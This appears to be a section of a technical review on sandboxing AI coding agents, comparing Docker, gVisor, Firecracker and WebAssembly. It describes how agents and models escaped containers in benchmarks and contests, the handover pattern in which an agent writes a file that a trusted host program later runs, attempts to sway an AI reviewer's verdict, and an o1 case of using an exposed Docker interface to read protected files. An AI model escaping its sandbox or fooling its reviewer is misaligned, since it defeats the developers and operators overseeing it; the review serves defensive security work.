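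Codex users can likewise hand approvals to a reviewer agent, which checks for problems such as attempts to send out data or search for credentials. It blocks the action if the review itself fails. But the reviewer sees only actions that already need approval, and because it is also a model, an attacker may be able to influence its verdict in ways that do not work on a kernel.

### Flaws that researchers have found

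Some flaws could be exploited before any of these controls took effect. When a user opens a project for the first time, Claude Code asks whether to trust it. Rashidi confirmed, in the US government's vulnerability database, two flaws that a project could exploit before the user answered. One, rated 8.8 out of 10 for severity, affected versions before 1.0.111 and let untrusted project code run. The other, rated 7.5, let a malicious project extract data, including the user's Anthropic keys, and Anthropic patched it in version 2.0.65.

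Both flaws were in how Claude Code starts up and loads projects, so a sandbox around shell commands would probably not have stopped them. Anthropic has since reduced the influence of project files in other ways. Since version 2.1.285, for instance, a project's settings can no longer re-enable unsandboxed retries that the user has disabled in their own settings.

In May 2026, coding agents became a category at Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest that pays researchers for demonstrating previously unknown flaws in current products. The targets were Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Rashidi reports that each entry had to work through ordinary use of the agent, such as opening a web page or project that the contestant controlled. The rules excluded attacks that only made the model say something forbidden and attacks that required the user to turn off the agent's protections.

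Contestants at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 successfully attacked Codex, Cursor and Claude Code. One team earned $40,000 for a single flaw in how Codex handled input, and two entries broke Cursor. Hackread's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 Closes With $1.3 Million in Zero-Day Payouts* (2026) describes how Satoki Tsuji of Ikotas Labs used another flaw in Codex to run code on the host. Two demonstrations against Claude Code also worked, but the organisers ruled them "collisions", meaning someone had already reported the flaws. A collision affects the prize, but it is little reassurance to users, because the flaw still worked on the day.

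Trend Micro, the security company behind the contest, attributes the weaknesses in all three agents to overly powerful developer tools and misplaced trust between agents and users in *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026). Under the contest rules, vendors receive a technical report and have 90 days to release a fix before the organisers publish the details (securitypointbreak, 2026). Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google Pixel 10 Exploits Earned Hackers $560,000 at Pwn2Own* that the October contest in Ireland again paid for exploits of AI coding tools.

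Results like these show that flaws existed, but not how common they are or which agent is safest. They also aren't an assurance evaluation, because a contestant needs to find only one way through, and nobody at the contest checks whether a sandbox provides a stated set of protections. Users can test whether their own sandbox blocks a particular command, but this mainly checks that they have configured the sandbox properly.

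In July 2026, Pillar Security's *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) reported seven flaws across Cursor, Codex and two Google products, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In almost every case, the agent wrote a file that it was allowed to write, and a trusted program outside the sandbox later ran the file or relied on its contents. Development tools constantly run or rely on project files, because these files often define how the editor builds, tests and checks the code.

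The researchers found three other patterns. Some sandboxes blocked only a list of known dangers, and the list was incomplete. Some approval rules treated a command as safe because of its name, without checking its arguments. Some agents could reach a powerful background service that was not subject to the same restrictions.

Cursor's makers fixed the flaws in their editor. OpenAI patched the Codex-specific flaw and paid a bounty for a high-severity bug. Cohen and colleagues report that a flaw shared by Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI has also been fixed. Google did not patch the two Antigravity flaws, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*. It accepted the reports as valid but lowered their severity, arguing that the flaws were hard to exploit because an attacker would first have to get a developer to trust a malicious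 project. Pillar replied that this is an everyday risk with coding agents, which seems right, since developers routinely open code that strangers wrote.

Pillar sells a product that watches for this kind of handover between an agent and a trusted program, so it has an interest in stressing the danger. But the vendors' fixes are good evidence that the flaws were real. Claude Code was not among the four products, but that is little evidence about whether it has similar flaws. Claude Code and Codex both have lists of protected files that guard against the same problem. Like the lists Pillar criticised, they protect only the files that somebody thought to include. A new editor extension that takes instructions from an unlisted file could open a gap without any change to the agent.

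This pattern is also hard to audit, because the agent's log would show an ordinary edit to a project file, and the harmful command would run later in a different program. Codex can export a structured record of approvals and tool results, but this is off by default and covers only what Codex does. Cohen and colleagues want a record that links each file the agent wrote to the program that later acted on it.

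### Who uses a sandbox

There is little evidence on how many developers isolate their agents. Prasakis ran an online survey to help design SideKernel and published the results in October 2026. Of 80 respondents, 68 used coding agents. Among those, 26 (38.2 percent) used a sandbox, 7 (10.3 percent) had stopped using one, and 35 (51.5 percent) had never used one.

The survey was informal, and Prasakis treats its results as anecdotal. Respondents came from his professional network, a startup community in Zurich, and the forums and chat channels of Georgia Tech, where he was a student. About a third of the agent users worked in cybersecurity. Prasakis therefore thinks actual use is probably well below 38.2 percent.

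On the other hand, the survey's wording, "an isolation environment", may have led it to undercount sandbox users. The tools people named were mostly separate products, such as Docker Sandboxes and full virtual machines. Seven of the 35 respondents who said they had never used a sandbox also said the one built into their agent was sufficient. Counting those seven would raise the share of users to 48.5 percent. There may be others, since 26 respondents used Codex, which has its sandbox on by default, and some may not have thought of it as an isolation environment.

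The 33 current and former users mostly complained about inconvenience. Eight said they had to set up their tools and logins again, eight had trouble with ports and networking, and seven found it hard or slow to share files between the sandbox and the host. Nine of the 26 current users reported no significant difficulties. Six of the seven former users said the security benefit was not worth the effort.

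Inconvenience was a less common reason among those who had never used a sandbox. Only four had looked into one and found it too difficult. Nine thought the benefit was not worth the effort, 11 did not know of any good options, and 21 had never considered it. Making sandboxes easier to use would do little for people who never look for one, so the default setting probably affects them more. Of the 68 agent users in the survey, 59 used Claude Code, where the sandbox is off by default.

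## Docker containers and tests of whether they hold

A container confines a command with the same kernel features as the Linux sandboxes in Claude Code and Codex. Those sandboxes leave most of the host's files readable by default, but a command in a container can't read any of them unless the user adds them, so the developer's secret key can be left out. However, people often add too much, and every container still relies on the host's kernel. In tests from 2026, AI models easily escaped badly configured containers. Only a few attempts to escape well-configured ones have been published, and their results are mixed.

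### How Docker builds a container

Docker, the best-known tool for running containers, starts from an image, which bundles an application with the libraries and system files it needs but contains no kernel. To run `pip install` in a container, Docker uses a small program called runc, which has the kernel prepare a process in four ways:

1. Namespaces change what the process can see. They work as in bubblewrap, except that the file tree comes from the image instead of the host.
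2. A control group limits what the process can consume. The kernel adds up the memory, processor time and number of processes that the whole group uses and can cap each of them, so a test suite that keeps starting new processes can't freeze the host.
3. Dropped privileges limit what the process can ask for. Linux divides the powers of root, the administrator account, into about forty capabilities, such as mounting disks or loading code into the kernel. The kernel refuses a request that needs a missing capability, even if the request comes from root.
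4. A seccomp filter blocks certain system calls altogether.

A white paper by the security company NCC Group also covers mandatory access control, a further set of kernel rules that programs in the container can't switch off.

Once runc has done this, it starts pip, which is still an ordinary process on the host. The online CRA Guide therefore recommends thinking of containers as sandboxes for processes rather than as lightweight virtual machines.

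### What the shared kernel means

These restrictions exist only in the kernel's records. When pip opens a file, its system call goes to the same kernel that serves the developer's browser and email, and that kernel looks up which file tree applies to pip. Code that takes control of the kernel can change or ignore the records, and the container then gives no protection.

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, considers containers generally weaker than virtual machines because a kernel typically has more for attackers to target than a hypervisor (also called a virtual machine monitor).

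Linux has many such flaws. Help Net Security's *AI agents escape significantly less once you close the door* (2026) describes one that lets an ordinary user become root. The Chinese company Tencent found it with the help of an AI system, after it had been in the kernel for about nine years. In November 2026, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reported that a single automated run had confirmed 948 flaws of this general type in Linux. The run cost $1.2 million, or roughly $1,300 per flaw.

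Code in a container probably can't reach all 948, because some will be in parts of the kernel that the container isn't allowed to use. OpenAI's system also generated patches, so people who update promptly may end up safer. But others could run a similar search and keep the results secret.

A user namespace, which Docker does not use by default, maps root inside the container to an ordinary user outside it, so a process that escapes has little power. But iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face* warns that user namespaces may make security worse. This is probably because they let ordinary users call parts of the kernel that normally only root can call, and those parts have flaws too. Ubuntu restricts user namespaces for much the same reason.

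Linux containers need a Linux kernel, so on a Mac or Windows computer Docker runs them inside a Linux virtual machine. Code that escapes a container is still inside that virtual machine. This protects the user's computer less if the virtual machine can access the user's folders, as it often can.

### Default and hardened configurations

By default, Docker drops many capabilities and applies its own seccomp filter. But it normally runs the program as root, lets it write anywhere in the container's file system, and doesn't limit its memory or processor time.

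The consultancy Xebia gives an example of a stricter configuration that removes every capability, prevents the process from gaining new ones, and runs the program as an unprivileged user. The file tree is read-only, apart from a 64-megabyte temporary area from which programs can't run. The container is limited to 256 megabytes of memory, one processor and 100 processes. The configuration also identifies the image by a cryptographic fingerprint, so nobody can substitute another image unnoticed.

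The table applies the three questions from the failing-test example to both configurations.

| Question | Docker's defaults | Hardened container |
|---|---|---|
| Can the code read the key? | Only if the developer shares a folder that contains it or passes it in | The same |
| Can it send data to an unapproved address? | Yes | Yes on Docker's standard network; no if the network is off; a proxy can limit traffic to approved domains |
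| What must fail before it controls the host? | The container software or the host's kernel | The same, but the code has fewer privileges and system calls with which to exploit a flaw |

Most hardening options improve only the last answer. Xebia's example keeps Docker's standard network, so a malicious package that found a key could still send it out. The first answer depends almost entirely on what the developer shares. If they share their whole home directory so that the agent can use their Git settings, they also give the agent the key, however strict the other options are.

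Strict settings also suit a finished application better than an agent. With Xebia's options, pip can't install anything into the read-only file system, packages with compiled code won't load from the temporary area, and a large test suite may run out of memory. The developer could put the packages into the image beforehand, but an agent often discovers what it needs only as it works. These limits can lead people to loosen one option after another.

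Some Docker options remove nearly all the protection a container provides. Privileged mode gives the container almost all of root's powers and access to the host's devices. Sharing Docker's control socket, through which Docker receives commands, effectively gives the container root access to the host. Developers share it because an agent that has to build or test containers needs to use Docker. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, reports that researchers have shown coding agents, including Codex, abusing this access to leave their workspace.

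Hardening the container also doesn't fix the handover problem Pillar Security found in the shell sandboxes, because a trusted program on the host may still run what the agent wrote in the project folder.

### SandboxEscapeBench

In *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI models can exploit such mistakes. They used SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute. Each of its 18 tasks puts a model in a container with a planted weakness and asks it to read a text file on the host. Four of the weaknesses are in Kubernetes and similar management software, eight are in the container's configuration or the software that runs it, and six are at the kernel level.

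The model gets a shell, network access and, in most tasks, root rights inside the container, but no web search. It is told to escape but not which weakness to look for. The "host" is itself a virtual machine, so a model that gets out of the container is still confined. The researchers wrote a working solution for every task to make sure the task was possible. They gave each model five attempts per task, each with up to 2.5 million tokens (the short pieces of text that models process).

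One expert graded the difficulty of the tasks from 1 to 5, and two others largely agreed. The table shows how Claude Opus 4.5, one of the two best models in the first round, did at each grade.

| Grade | Tasks | Typical weakness | Estimated time for a human expert | Runs in which Opus 4.5 escaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Obvious misconfiguration | Under 10 minutes | All |
| 2 | 3 | Excessive privileges | 10 to 30 minutes | All |
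| 3 | 7 | Less obvious privileges; known flaws in the kernel or container software | 30 minutes to 2 hours | 40% |
| 4 | 2 | Known flaws in Kubernetes | 30 minutes to 1 hour | None |
| 5 | 3 | Complex flaws in the kernel or container software | 1 to 2 hours | None |

Opus 4.5 escaped in 44 of its 90 runs (49 percent). Since 14 of those escapes were at grade 3 and none were at grades 4 and 5, we can infer that it escaped in all 30 runs at grades 1 and 2. GPT-5 did about equally well, also escaping in 40 percent of runs at grade 3 and in none at higher grades. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, escaped in 18 percent of its runs overall. Many runs cost about a dollar, so an attacker could afford to try repeatedly.

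The results at the easy grades are probably the most useful for developers. UK AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* points out that mistakes like these arise easily in developer tools and hastily built prototypes. Owners can also fix these mistakes without waiting for a patch.

In another experiment, Marchand and colleagues told the models what the weakness was. Opus 4.5's success on the hard tasks roughly doubled, so finding the weakness had been a large part of the difficulty. GPT-5 hardly improved when it had plenty of tokens. The researchers suspect that the hint narrowed its search too early.

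The newer GPT-5.2 escaped in 27 percent of runs, compared with 50 percent for GPT-5. Marchand and colleagues suggest that a change in training may have weakened its skills as an agent. It may also have been less willing to try. In their data, GPT-5.2 refused 4 of the 18 tasks in its first reply, and in 92 percent of its failures it stopped before using up its tokens. The benchmark therefore measures willingness as well as ability, so a low score from a reluctant model is weak evidence that the container would hold.

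### Claude Mythos Preview and the limits of the benchmark

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, less than five months after it released Opus 4.5. Mythos Preview solved all 18 tasks at least once, including those at the top grades, where earlier scores had been zero. Marchand and colleagues compare this with 56 percent for Opus 4.5. Their earlier figure for Opus 4.5 was 49 percent. The new one may count tasks instead of runs, since 10 of 18 tasks is 56 percent.

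The researchers gave the newer models up to 100 million tokens per attempt, 40 times the original budget. In the first round, each tenfold increase in tokens had raised the success rate by roughly the same amount. Some of Mythos Preview's lead may therefore come from the larger budget, and nobody has published results for Opus 4.5 with the same budget.

A model that solves every task at least once can still fail in some runs. Mythos Preview failed in 14, so if it made the usual 90 runs, it escaped in about 84 percent of them. In all 14 failures, the sandbox had stopped responding after the model's attempts to break out. Three other new models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5, each failed about 30 times, and roughly half to two thirds of those failures were crashes. Some crashes took down the whole virtual machine. Even a failed escape can do damage, since an attack of that kind from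 an ordinary container on a Linux laptop could crash the laptop.

Every planted weakness was already public, with a known way to exploit it, and the most recent dates from 2024. According to AISI, every successful escape in the first round used a previously disclosed flaw. A well-configured container on an up-to-date host would have none of the 18 planted weaknesses. The researchers did not test unknown flaws or escapes from virtual machines, and nothing monitored the agents or tried to stop them. In a monitored system, a crash or a long series of strange commands might well alert someone.

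For these reasons, Marchand and colleagues warn against reading the success rates as the chance of a break-in to a defended system. The rates also don't measure how often an agent would try to escape on its own, because the models were asked to escape and told they had permission.

In 2024, OpenAI tested its o1 model on a security exercise. The model found that Docker's control interface was exposed on the machine running the test, and used it to read protected files. It had been assigned a hacking task, so this was hardly a spontaneous escape, but the exposed interface was not a planned part of the exercise.

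While Marchand and colleagues were building the benchmark, models similarly reached the file by four routes the designers had not intended. Two relied on default login credentials for the virtual machine, and the other two on a different flaw in the same old kernel. The designers had been looking for weaknesses but missed these routes, which they then closed.

### Tests of hardened containers

Few researchers have tested containers that are supposed to be secure. Rashidi's review lists only six papers on escapes and adversarial benchmarks, and some of them study something else. RedCode, for example, tests whether agents will write or run risky code, which depends more on the model's judgment than on the strength of the container.

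The clearest test comes from Escape, a security company that sponsored the article in Help Net Security. Its researcher Arnaud Fanthomme put four Claude models in eleven containers and asked them to read a file on the host. Nine containers had a misconfiguration, and he hardened the other two as well as he knew how. One was an ordinary container started by runc, and the other added gVisor, which puts a second kernel between the code and the host. He told the models that the exercise was authorised and that they had to get out, but not what, if anything, was wrong with the container.

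No model escaped either hardened container, but Claude Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5 all escaped the first eight misconfigured ones, and Opus 5.5 also escaped the ninth. Haiku, the cheapest model, escaped only five, but each escape took less than four minutes and cost less than 30 cents. All the models received the same instructions for every container, so the results differed between containers because of their configuration.

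This is encouraging for people who configure containers carefully, but the sample is tiny. Opus 5 made three attempts on each hardened container. If the other models made one each, as the total of 63 runs suggests, there were only six attempts per container. Even if each attempt had a 39 percent chance of success, all six would fail about one time in twenty.

The attempts were also short. Each had a budget of two dollars, and when the stronger models could not escape a container, they stopped after trying 7 to 22 things. An attacker with a valuable target would presumably spend more.

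The Coalition for Secure AI describes a report of a second test, in which nine frontier models worked against a sandbox that combined Docker's network isolation with Landlock and seccomp filters. Models independently found a gap in the filters, which did not cover every form of system call that the kernel accepts. Nobody seems to have planted this gap. It resembles the incomplete lists that Pillar Security criticised in coding agents, although the builders of this sandbox had tried to harden it.

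The coalition's account is second-hand and leaves unclear how many of the nine models reached the host. Still, the two results are compatible: hardening removes the easy ways out, but it depends on people writing the rules correctly, and a model with enough time may find gaps they missed.

### The NCSC's advice to start with a hypervisor

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) does not consider an ordinary container a strong security boundary on its own. According to Marchand and colleagues' summary of its 2022 and 2024 guidance, a hypervisor should be the minimum. The container then runs inside the virtual machine and removes network access and other privileges the program does not need. Marchand and colleagues also recommend treating plain Docker as insufficient by default.

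SandboxEscapeBench used nearly the same arrangement to protect its own infrastructure. For the failing test, this arrangement would protect the rest of the developer's computer even if the package exploited a kernel flaw, but it would not protect a key copied into the virtual machine. A compromised virtual machine can also attack other machines on the network, much like a compromised physical computer inside the organisation, according to course notes from Rutgers University.

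A hypervisor can also fail to contain an agent. *The Ideal Versus the Real* (2019), a history of virtual machines and containers, explains that a virtual machine may run as a process on the host or depend on a module in the host's kernel. Dinaburg (2026), in *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model for security work, escaped from an ordinary virtual machine three times, the last time through previously unknown flaws. "Bare minimum" therefore seems the right description, at least for agents that skilled.

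The NCSC has since issued interim advice specifically on agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the advice, from August 2026, recommends robust sandboxes for higher-risk uses, with network access off by default where possible and a list of allowed connections or a proxy for the access an agent needs. It also recommends giving agents only short-lived credentials with narrow rights, and logging what they do. The NCSC warns that agents may find weaknesses in the sandbox itself.

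The technology news site DIGIT reports that, for the riskiest work, the NCSC considers the most robust option to be a disconnected environment with tools and information downloaded in advance. The developer with the failing test could download the missing package first and then let the agent work offline. A malicious package would have no network connection to send the key over. As with a prebuilt image, though, the developer would have to know in advance which packages the agent needs.

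### Why developers still use containers

Containers start quickly and use little extra memory because they don't boot their own kernel. MITRE notes that they slow programs down less than virtual machines do. This matters for agents because a framework may start a fresh environment for every task and run many at once. Marchand and colleagues say much open-source agent software relies on standard Docker for performance and compatibility. About a third of the projects in Wei's study used containers.

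Packaging is probably just as important. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) describes a container as a stand-alone package for an application. A team can put the right version of Python, the libraries and the test tools into one image, so every developer and agent gets the same environment. If an agent ruins its environment, the framework discards the container and starts another from the same image.

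Containers still offer these advantages when they run inside another isolation boundary. The CRA Guide notes that cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services run some customers' containers inside microVMs, often without the customers noticing. Developers keep the images and commands they know, and the provider adds a separate kernel underneath.

A separate kernel isn't always an option, for instance on a machine that can't run virtual machines. The security consultancy ivision suggests combining the available container controls in a similar case, where untrusted programs have to run on a kernel that also handles sensitive data. This may be enough for an agent whose worst likely failure is deleting the wrong files, provided the developer shares only the project folder and keeps a backup of it.

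## gVisor, Firecracker and WebAssembly

In an ordinary container, the agent's code sends its system calls straight to the host's kernel. gVisor, Firecracker and WebAssembly each put another layer of software in between, so a flaw in Linux no longer gives the code a direct way to take over the machine. They probably slow down an agent less than developers fear if it spends much of its time waiting for a model. But none of them controls which files the developer shares or where the code may send data. In two failures that researchers reported in 2026, the virtual machine's own boundary held. The weak point was a shared file system in one and a network filter in the other.

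gVisor, Firecracker and WebAssembly each handle a file read differently. Suppose the failing test reads `settings.json` from the project folder. In a container, the host's kernel opens the file and returns its contents.

### gVisor

gVisor is an open-source program from Google that acts as a kernel for the code inside it, while the host treats it as an ordinary program. Its core, the Sentry, contains its own versions of Linux's system calls, file systems, network software and process table. Google's engineers wrote it in Go, a language that prevents most of the memory errors attackers exploit in C programs such as Linux. gVisor's developers give the example of a program that asks for its own process number. The Sentry looks the number up in its own table and answers, and the host's kernel receives no request at all.

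Reading `settings.json` involves more steps, because the file is on the host's disk:

1. The test asks to open the file. By default, gVisor uses seccomp to catch the system call and pass it to the Sentry. (Containers use the same feature to block calls.)
2. The Sentry checks whether the path lies in a directory the developer has shared. When the sandbox started, a companion process outside it, the gofer, gave the Sentry a handle to each of those directories.
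3. The Sentry opens the file through that handle with a system call of its own, and the host's kernel reads the data.
4. The Sentry passes the data to the test.

The read still reaches the host's kernel, but the Sentry creates the request. Many attacks on a kernel depend on a rare system call or an unusual argument, and code inside gVisor can't send either one to the host directly.

Until 2023, the gofer normally carried out every file operation, and the Sentry could not open host files. gVisor (2023) explains that Google had designed the gofer for remote file systems, whose access keys it wanted to keep out of the sandbox. For local files, going through the gofer added a lot of delay and little benefit. Letting the Sentry open shared files directly made gVisor faster, but it also gave the Sentry more privileges and left gVisor more reliant on Linux to keep the Sentry inside the shared directories.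 gVisor's *Filesystem* describes direct access as the current default and the old arrangement as a stricter, slower option.

gVisor's default handling of writes suits agents fairly well. When pip installs a package into the system directories, gVisor keeps the changes in a separate layer, so the original image doesn't change. But changes to a shared folder reach the host, so gVisor doesn't fix the handover problem that Pillar Security found.

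gVisor's *Security Model* lists what else reaches the host. The Sentry makes system calls for timers, signals and coordination between threads, and it exchanges network packets through a virtual network card. The processor runs the code's ordinary instructions directly, so gVisor offers little protection against side channels, which reveal other programs' data through the hardware's timing and similar effects. It also relies on the host's control groups to stop a program from using up the machine's memory.

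To control the host, an attacker would normally have to take over the Sentry and then exploit the host's kernel through the few system calls the Sentry is allowed to make. The Sentry and the host's kernel share no code, so a single bug is unlikely to compromise both.

It is unclear whether gVisor isolates code as strongly as a virtual machine does. gVisor's developers call virtual machines the gold standard in one document, but warn in another that a virtual machine can expose complex device code in the host's kernel. Escape's small test can't settle the question, because the models failed to break out of both the gVisor container and the ordinary one when these were hardened.

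Several companies run agents' code in gVisor. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a gVisor container that runs code for Claude in the claude.ai chat service and keeps files only for the session. Tencent starts millions of gVisor sandboxes a day to train agents. Modal, which rents out sandboxes, offers a choice of gVisor or virtual machines. Agent Sandbox, a project for running agents on Kubernetes, recommends gVisor where a cluster's machines can't run virtual machines of their own.

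### Programs that break under gVisor

gVisor reimplements Linux, so a program can fail if the Sentry lacks a function or behaves slightly differently. Tan, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent*, measured how often this happens. They took 74,379 coding tasks from ten datasets and ran each one in an ordinary container and in gVisor. Tencent uses such tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task and gets a reward if the tests pass. A failure that the sandbox caused would therefore penalise a correct answer.

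The table shows the share of tasks that passed in all ten datasets together and in three of them.

| Dataset | Tasks | Ordinary container | gVisor before fixes | gVisor after fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 74,379 | 86.78% | 85.18% | 86.91% |
| SWE-smith | 38,513 | 99.37% | 97.42% | 99.31% |
| SWE-rebench | 21,336 | 83.33% | 83.33% | 83.77% |
| Multi-SWE-RL | 7,046 | 27.73% | 20.49% | 26.81% |

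gVisor's slight overall lead is presumably noise, since a sandbox has no obvious way to make correct code pass more often. The total also hides differences that cancel out. After the fixes, gVisor passed about 65 fewer tasks than the ordinary container on Multi-SWE-RL and about 94 more on SWE-rebench. Still, the remaining gap is tiny next to the 13 percent of tasks that failed in the ordinary container too.

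Some of the failures were real bugs. An error in one system call made tmux, a program that keeps terminal sessions open, use 96.6 percent of a processor core while doing nothing useful. A missing function for copying parts of files made 16 tests fail in Syncthing, a file-sharing program.

Other failures seemed to be caused by gVisor but were not. One Android build often failed under gVisor because two of its steps ran at once, and one deleted a folder while the other was still writing to it. The same build also failed in 5 of 7 runs in an ordinary container. gVisor's slower system calls only made the failure more likely.

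GitLab's *gVisor Runner Pipeline Failures* (2026) reports a similar experience on a smaller scale. During February 2026, the success rate of GitLab's test jobs under gVisor rose from about 60 percent to 88 percent after three compatibility fixes. GitLab attributed the remaining failures to older problems.

In both cases a few fixes solved most of the problems, but engineers had to find them first. Tan and colleagues used AI agents to sort through thousands of differences, and the gVisor project has accepted more than ten of their fixes. A developer working alone who hits one strange failure may well go back to Docker. That should happen less often as the fixes accumulate. The project now lists Claude Code and OpenClaw among the programs that work with gVisor.

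### Firecracker and other microVMs

Modern processors can run a second kernel in a restricted mode. Whenever that kernel tries to do something that would affect the real machine, the processor stops the kernel and returns control to the host. Linux has a component called KVM that manages this mode. A virtual machine monitor is an ordinary program on the host that uses KVM to create the virtual machine. It also imitates the hardware that the guest, the system inside the virtual machine, needs.

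Firecracker is a virtual machine monitor that Amazon Web Services built for its Lambda service, which runs customers' short programs. In a Firecracker microVM, the test's file read works like this:

1. The test asks the guest's own Linux kernel to open and read `settings.json`.
2. If the guest's kernel already has the contents in memory, it returns them, and the host has nothing to do.
3. Otherwise, the guest's kernel asks its virtual disk for the blocks that hold the file.
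4. Firecracker reads those blocks from one large file on the host, which contains the whole virtual disk, and hands them to the guest.

The host's kernel therefore handles a plain read of the large file and never looks up `settings.json`. According to nicolas-dorriere.fr's *A field guide to sandboxes for AI*, the kernel mostly handles requests to run the virtual machine and move data to and from its devices, instead of the full range of Linux system calls.

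For this to work, someone has to put `settings.json` on the virtual disk. Amazon designed Firecracker without a device for sharing a folder with the host, so a service typically copies or downloads the project into the microVM. This is less convenient than a shared folder, but it means the code cannot reach the developer's other files.

Firecracker originally emulated only five devices: a network card, a disk, a socket for communicating with the host, a text console, and just enough of a keyboard controller to shut the machine down. General-purpose monitors emulate many more, including some obsolete hardware. A hostile guest can send malformed requests to the code that emulates each device.

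A helper program called the jailer starts Firecracker under an account with few rights, in its own namespaces and control group. Firecracker then limits its own system calls with seccomp. An attacker who breaks out of the guest into the Firecracker process would land in something like a hardened container and would need another flaw to go further. A flaw in KVM could bypass these protections, because KVM is part of the host's kernel.

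Amazon's specification for a minimal guest allows up to 125 milliseconds from the start command to the first program, and about 5 megabytes of memory for the monitor on top of the guest's own memory. A guest's kernel keeps copies of recently read files in memory, and the host may keep the same data again. gVisor's developers accept that this duplication is faster in some cases but more wasteful.

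Vercel, which hosts web applications, runs its agent sandboxes in microVMs (Tuttle 2026, *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*). On Kubernetes, the usual choice is Kata Containers, which puts each group of containers in a small virtual machine. Podala Narasimha considers Kata and gVisor the two mature options for running generated code on Kubernetes.

A microVM needs a host that can use the processor's virtualization features. Many cloud servers are themselves virtual machines without access to these features, so the operator has to rent a physical machine or a virtual machine that can run others inside it. Tan and colleagues chose gVisor partly because it runs on ordinary cloud servers, which they found much cheaper.

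Red Hat's *Why your AI agent needs two sandboxes* (2026) compared the same agent container under Kata, which uses a virtual machine, under NVIDIA's OpenShell, and under both. OpenShell filters network traffic and applies Linux's own restrictions, but does not give the container a kernel separate from the host's. Red Hat sells a product based on Kata.

Code running under OpenShell alone exploited a known Linux flaw to affect another container on the same machine. The same attack failed under Kata. Kata alone did not stop a command from sending secrets to an unapproved server. OpenShell blocked that command, and using the two together stopped both attacks.

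The attack under Kata had no effect even inside the virtual machine. The test is therefore good evidence that a separate kernel can remove a particular danger. It is weak evidence that the boundary holds once an attacker controls the guest, and GPT-5.6-Cyber's escapes show that it doesn't always hold.

### WebAssembly

Browser makers created WebAssembly to run compiled programs safely inside web pages. A compiler turns a program into a module, and a runtime translates the module into instructions for the processor. The module has its own block of memory, and every address it uses is a position within that block. WebAssembly has no instruction for making a system call, so a module has to call a host function, provided by the surrounding program, to reach anything outside its memory.

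For the failing test, a file read might go as follows:

1. The runtime loads a version of the Python interpreter that somebody has compiled to WebAssembly, and the interpreter runs the test.
2. When the test opens `settings.json`, the interpreter calls the host function for opening files.
3. The host function checks whether the file is in a directory the developer has allowed. If so, it makes an ordinary system call to the host's kernel.
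4. The runtime copies the contents into the module's memory.

If the developer provides no function for opening host files, the code cannot read them. Some systems give the interpreter a temporary file system in memory instead, and the developer has to copy `settings.json` into it first.

Running Python in WebAssembly works well for small calculations but poorly for coding agents. Many Python packages include code in C or another compiled language, and pip normally downloads versions built for a particular operating system and processor. These packages must be recompiled to run in WebAssembly. Projects such as Pyodide have done this for many popular packages, but an agent may need one they haven't covered.

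Shell tools are even harder to run in WebAssembly, because a shell works by starting other programs and WebAssembly has no widely supported equivalent of the Linux calls for this. A test suite that starts Git, a compiler or a database will usually fail. An article quoted on Hacker News (2026) calls WebAssembly "not yet viable" for arbitrary code in arbitrary languages, but excellent for code whose build tools you control. These limits may be why so few projects in Wei's study used WebAssembly.

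Confinement can also fail through host functions. If a developer lets the agent use Git by adding a function that runs any shell command, the code can do whatever that function can do. A function meant to read files only in the project folder could return a secret key from the folder above if it handles `..` in a path carelessly. In both cases, the runtime would still confine the module to its own memory as intended.

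The damage from a sandbox escape depends heavily on where the sandbox runs. Terrarium, Cohere's sandbox for AI-written Python, relies on WebAssembly. CipherWatch's *Cohere Terrarium AI Sandbox Escape* (2026) reported a flaw in it, rated 9.3 out of 10 for severity, that let sandboxed code run on the host as root. The danger was greatest where Terrarium ran with high privileges or could read cloud credentials. An operator could have reduced the damage by putting the whole runtime in a container or microVM with few privileges.

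The table applies the three questions from the failing-test example to all three mechanisms.

| Question | gVisor | Firecracker microVM | WebAssembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the code read the key? | Only if the developer shares a folder that contains it or passes it in | Only if someone copies it onto the virtual disk or passes it in | Only if a host function gives access to it or someone passes it in |
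| Can it send data to an unapproved address? | Yes, unless the network is off or a filter stops it | Yes, unless the network is off or a filter stops it | Only if a host function opens connections without checking the address |
| What must fail before it controls the host? | The Sentry, and then the host's kernel | The monitor and its outer confinement, or KVM, or the hardware | The runtime, or a host function with too much power |

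### What the isolation costs

gVisor has a reputation for being slow, which rests partly on old measurements. Young, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *The True Cost of Containing*, studied its system calls, file access, network speed, memory use and start-up time. Edera, which sells a competing product based on virtualization, cites a 2019 result of system calls 2 to 11 times slower than normal. In an account of gVisor's use at the Chinese company Ant, gVisor (2021) put the cost of intercepting a call at about 800 nanoseconds, against about 70 for an ordinary Linux call.

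gVisor's developers have since replaced the slowest way of intercepting system calls and, in 2023, introduced direct file access. This made one common file operation more than twice as fast and cut the running time of realistic workloads by 12 percent. Those figures come from comparing two versions of gVisor, so they don't show how much slower it still was than an ordinary container.

The slowdown depends heavily on what a program does. gVisor's *Performance Guide* reports almost no slowdown for calculation, because the processor runs the program's instructions directly. Training a small neural network or converting a video therefore takes about as long as usual. The slowdown is worst for programs that do little work per system call, such as a database answering tiny requests or a web server sending out small files. Most of the guide's figures come from the old, slow interception method,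 so they overstate the current slowdown.

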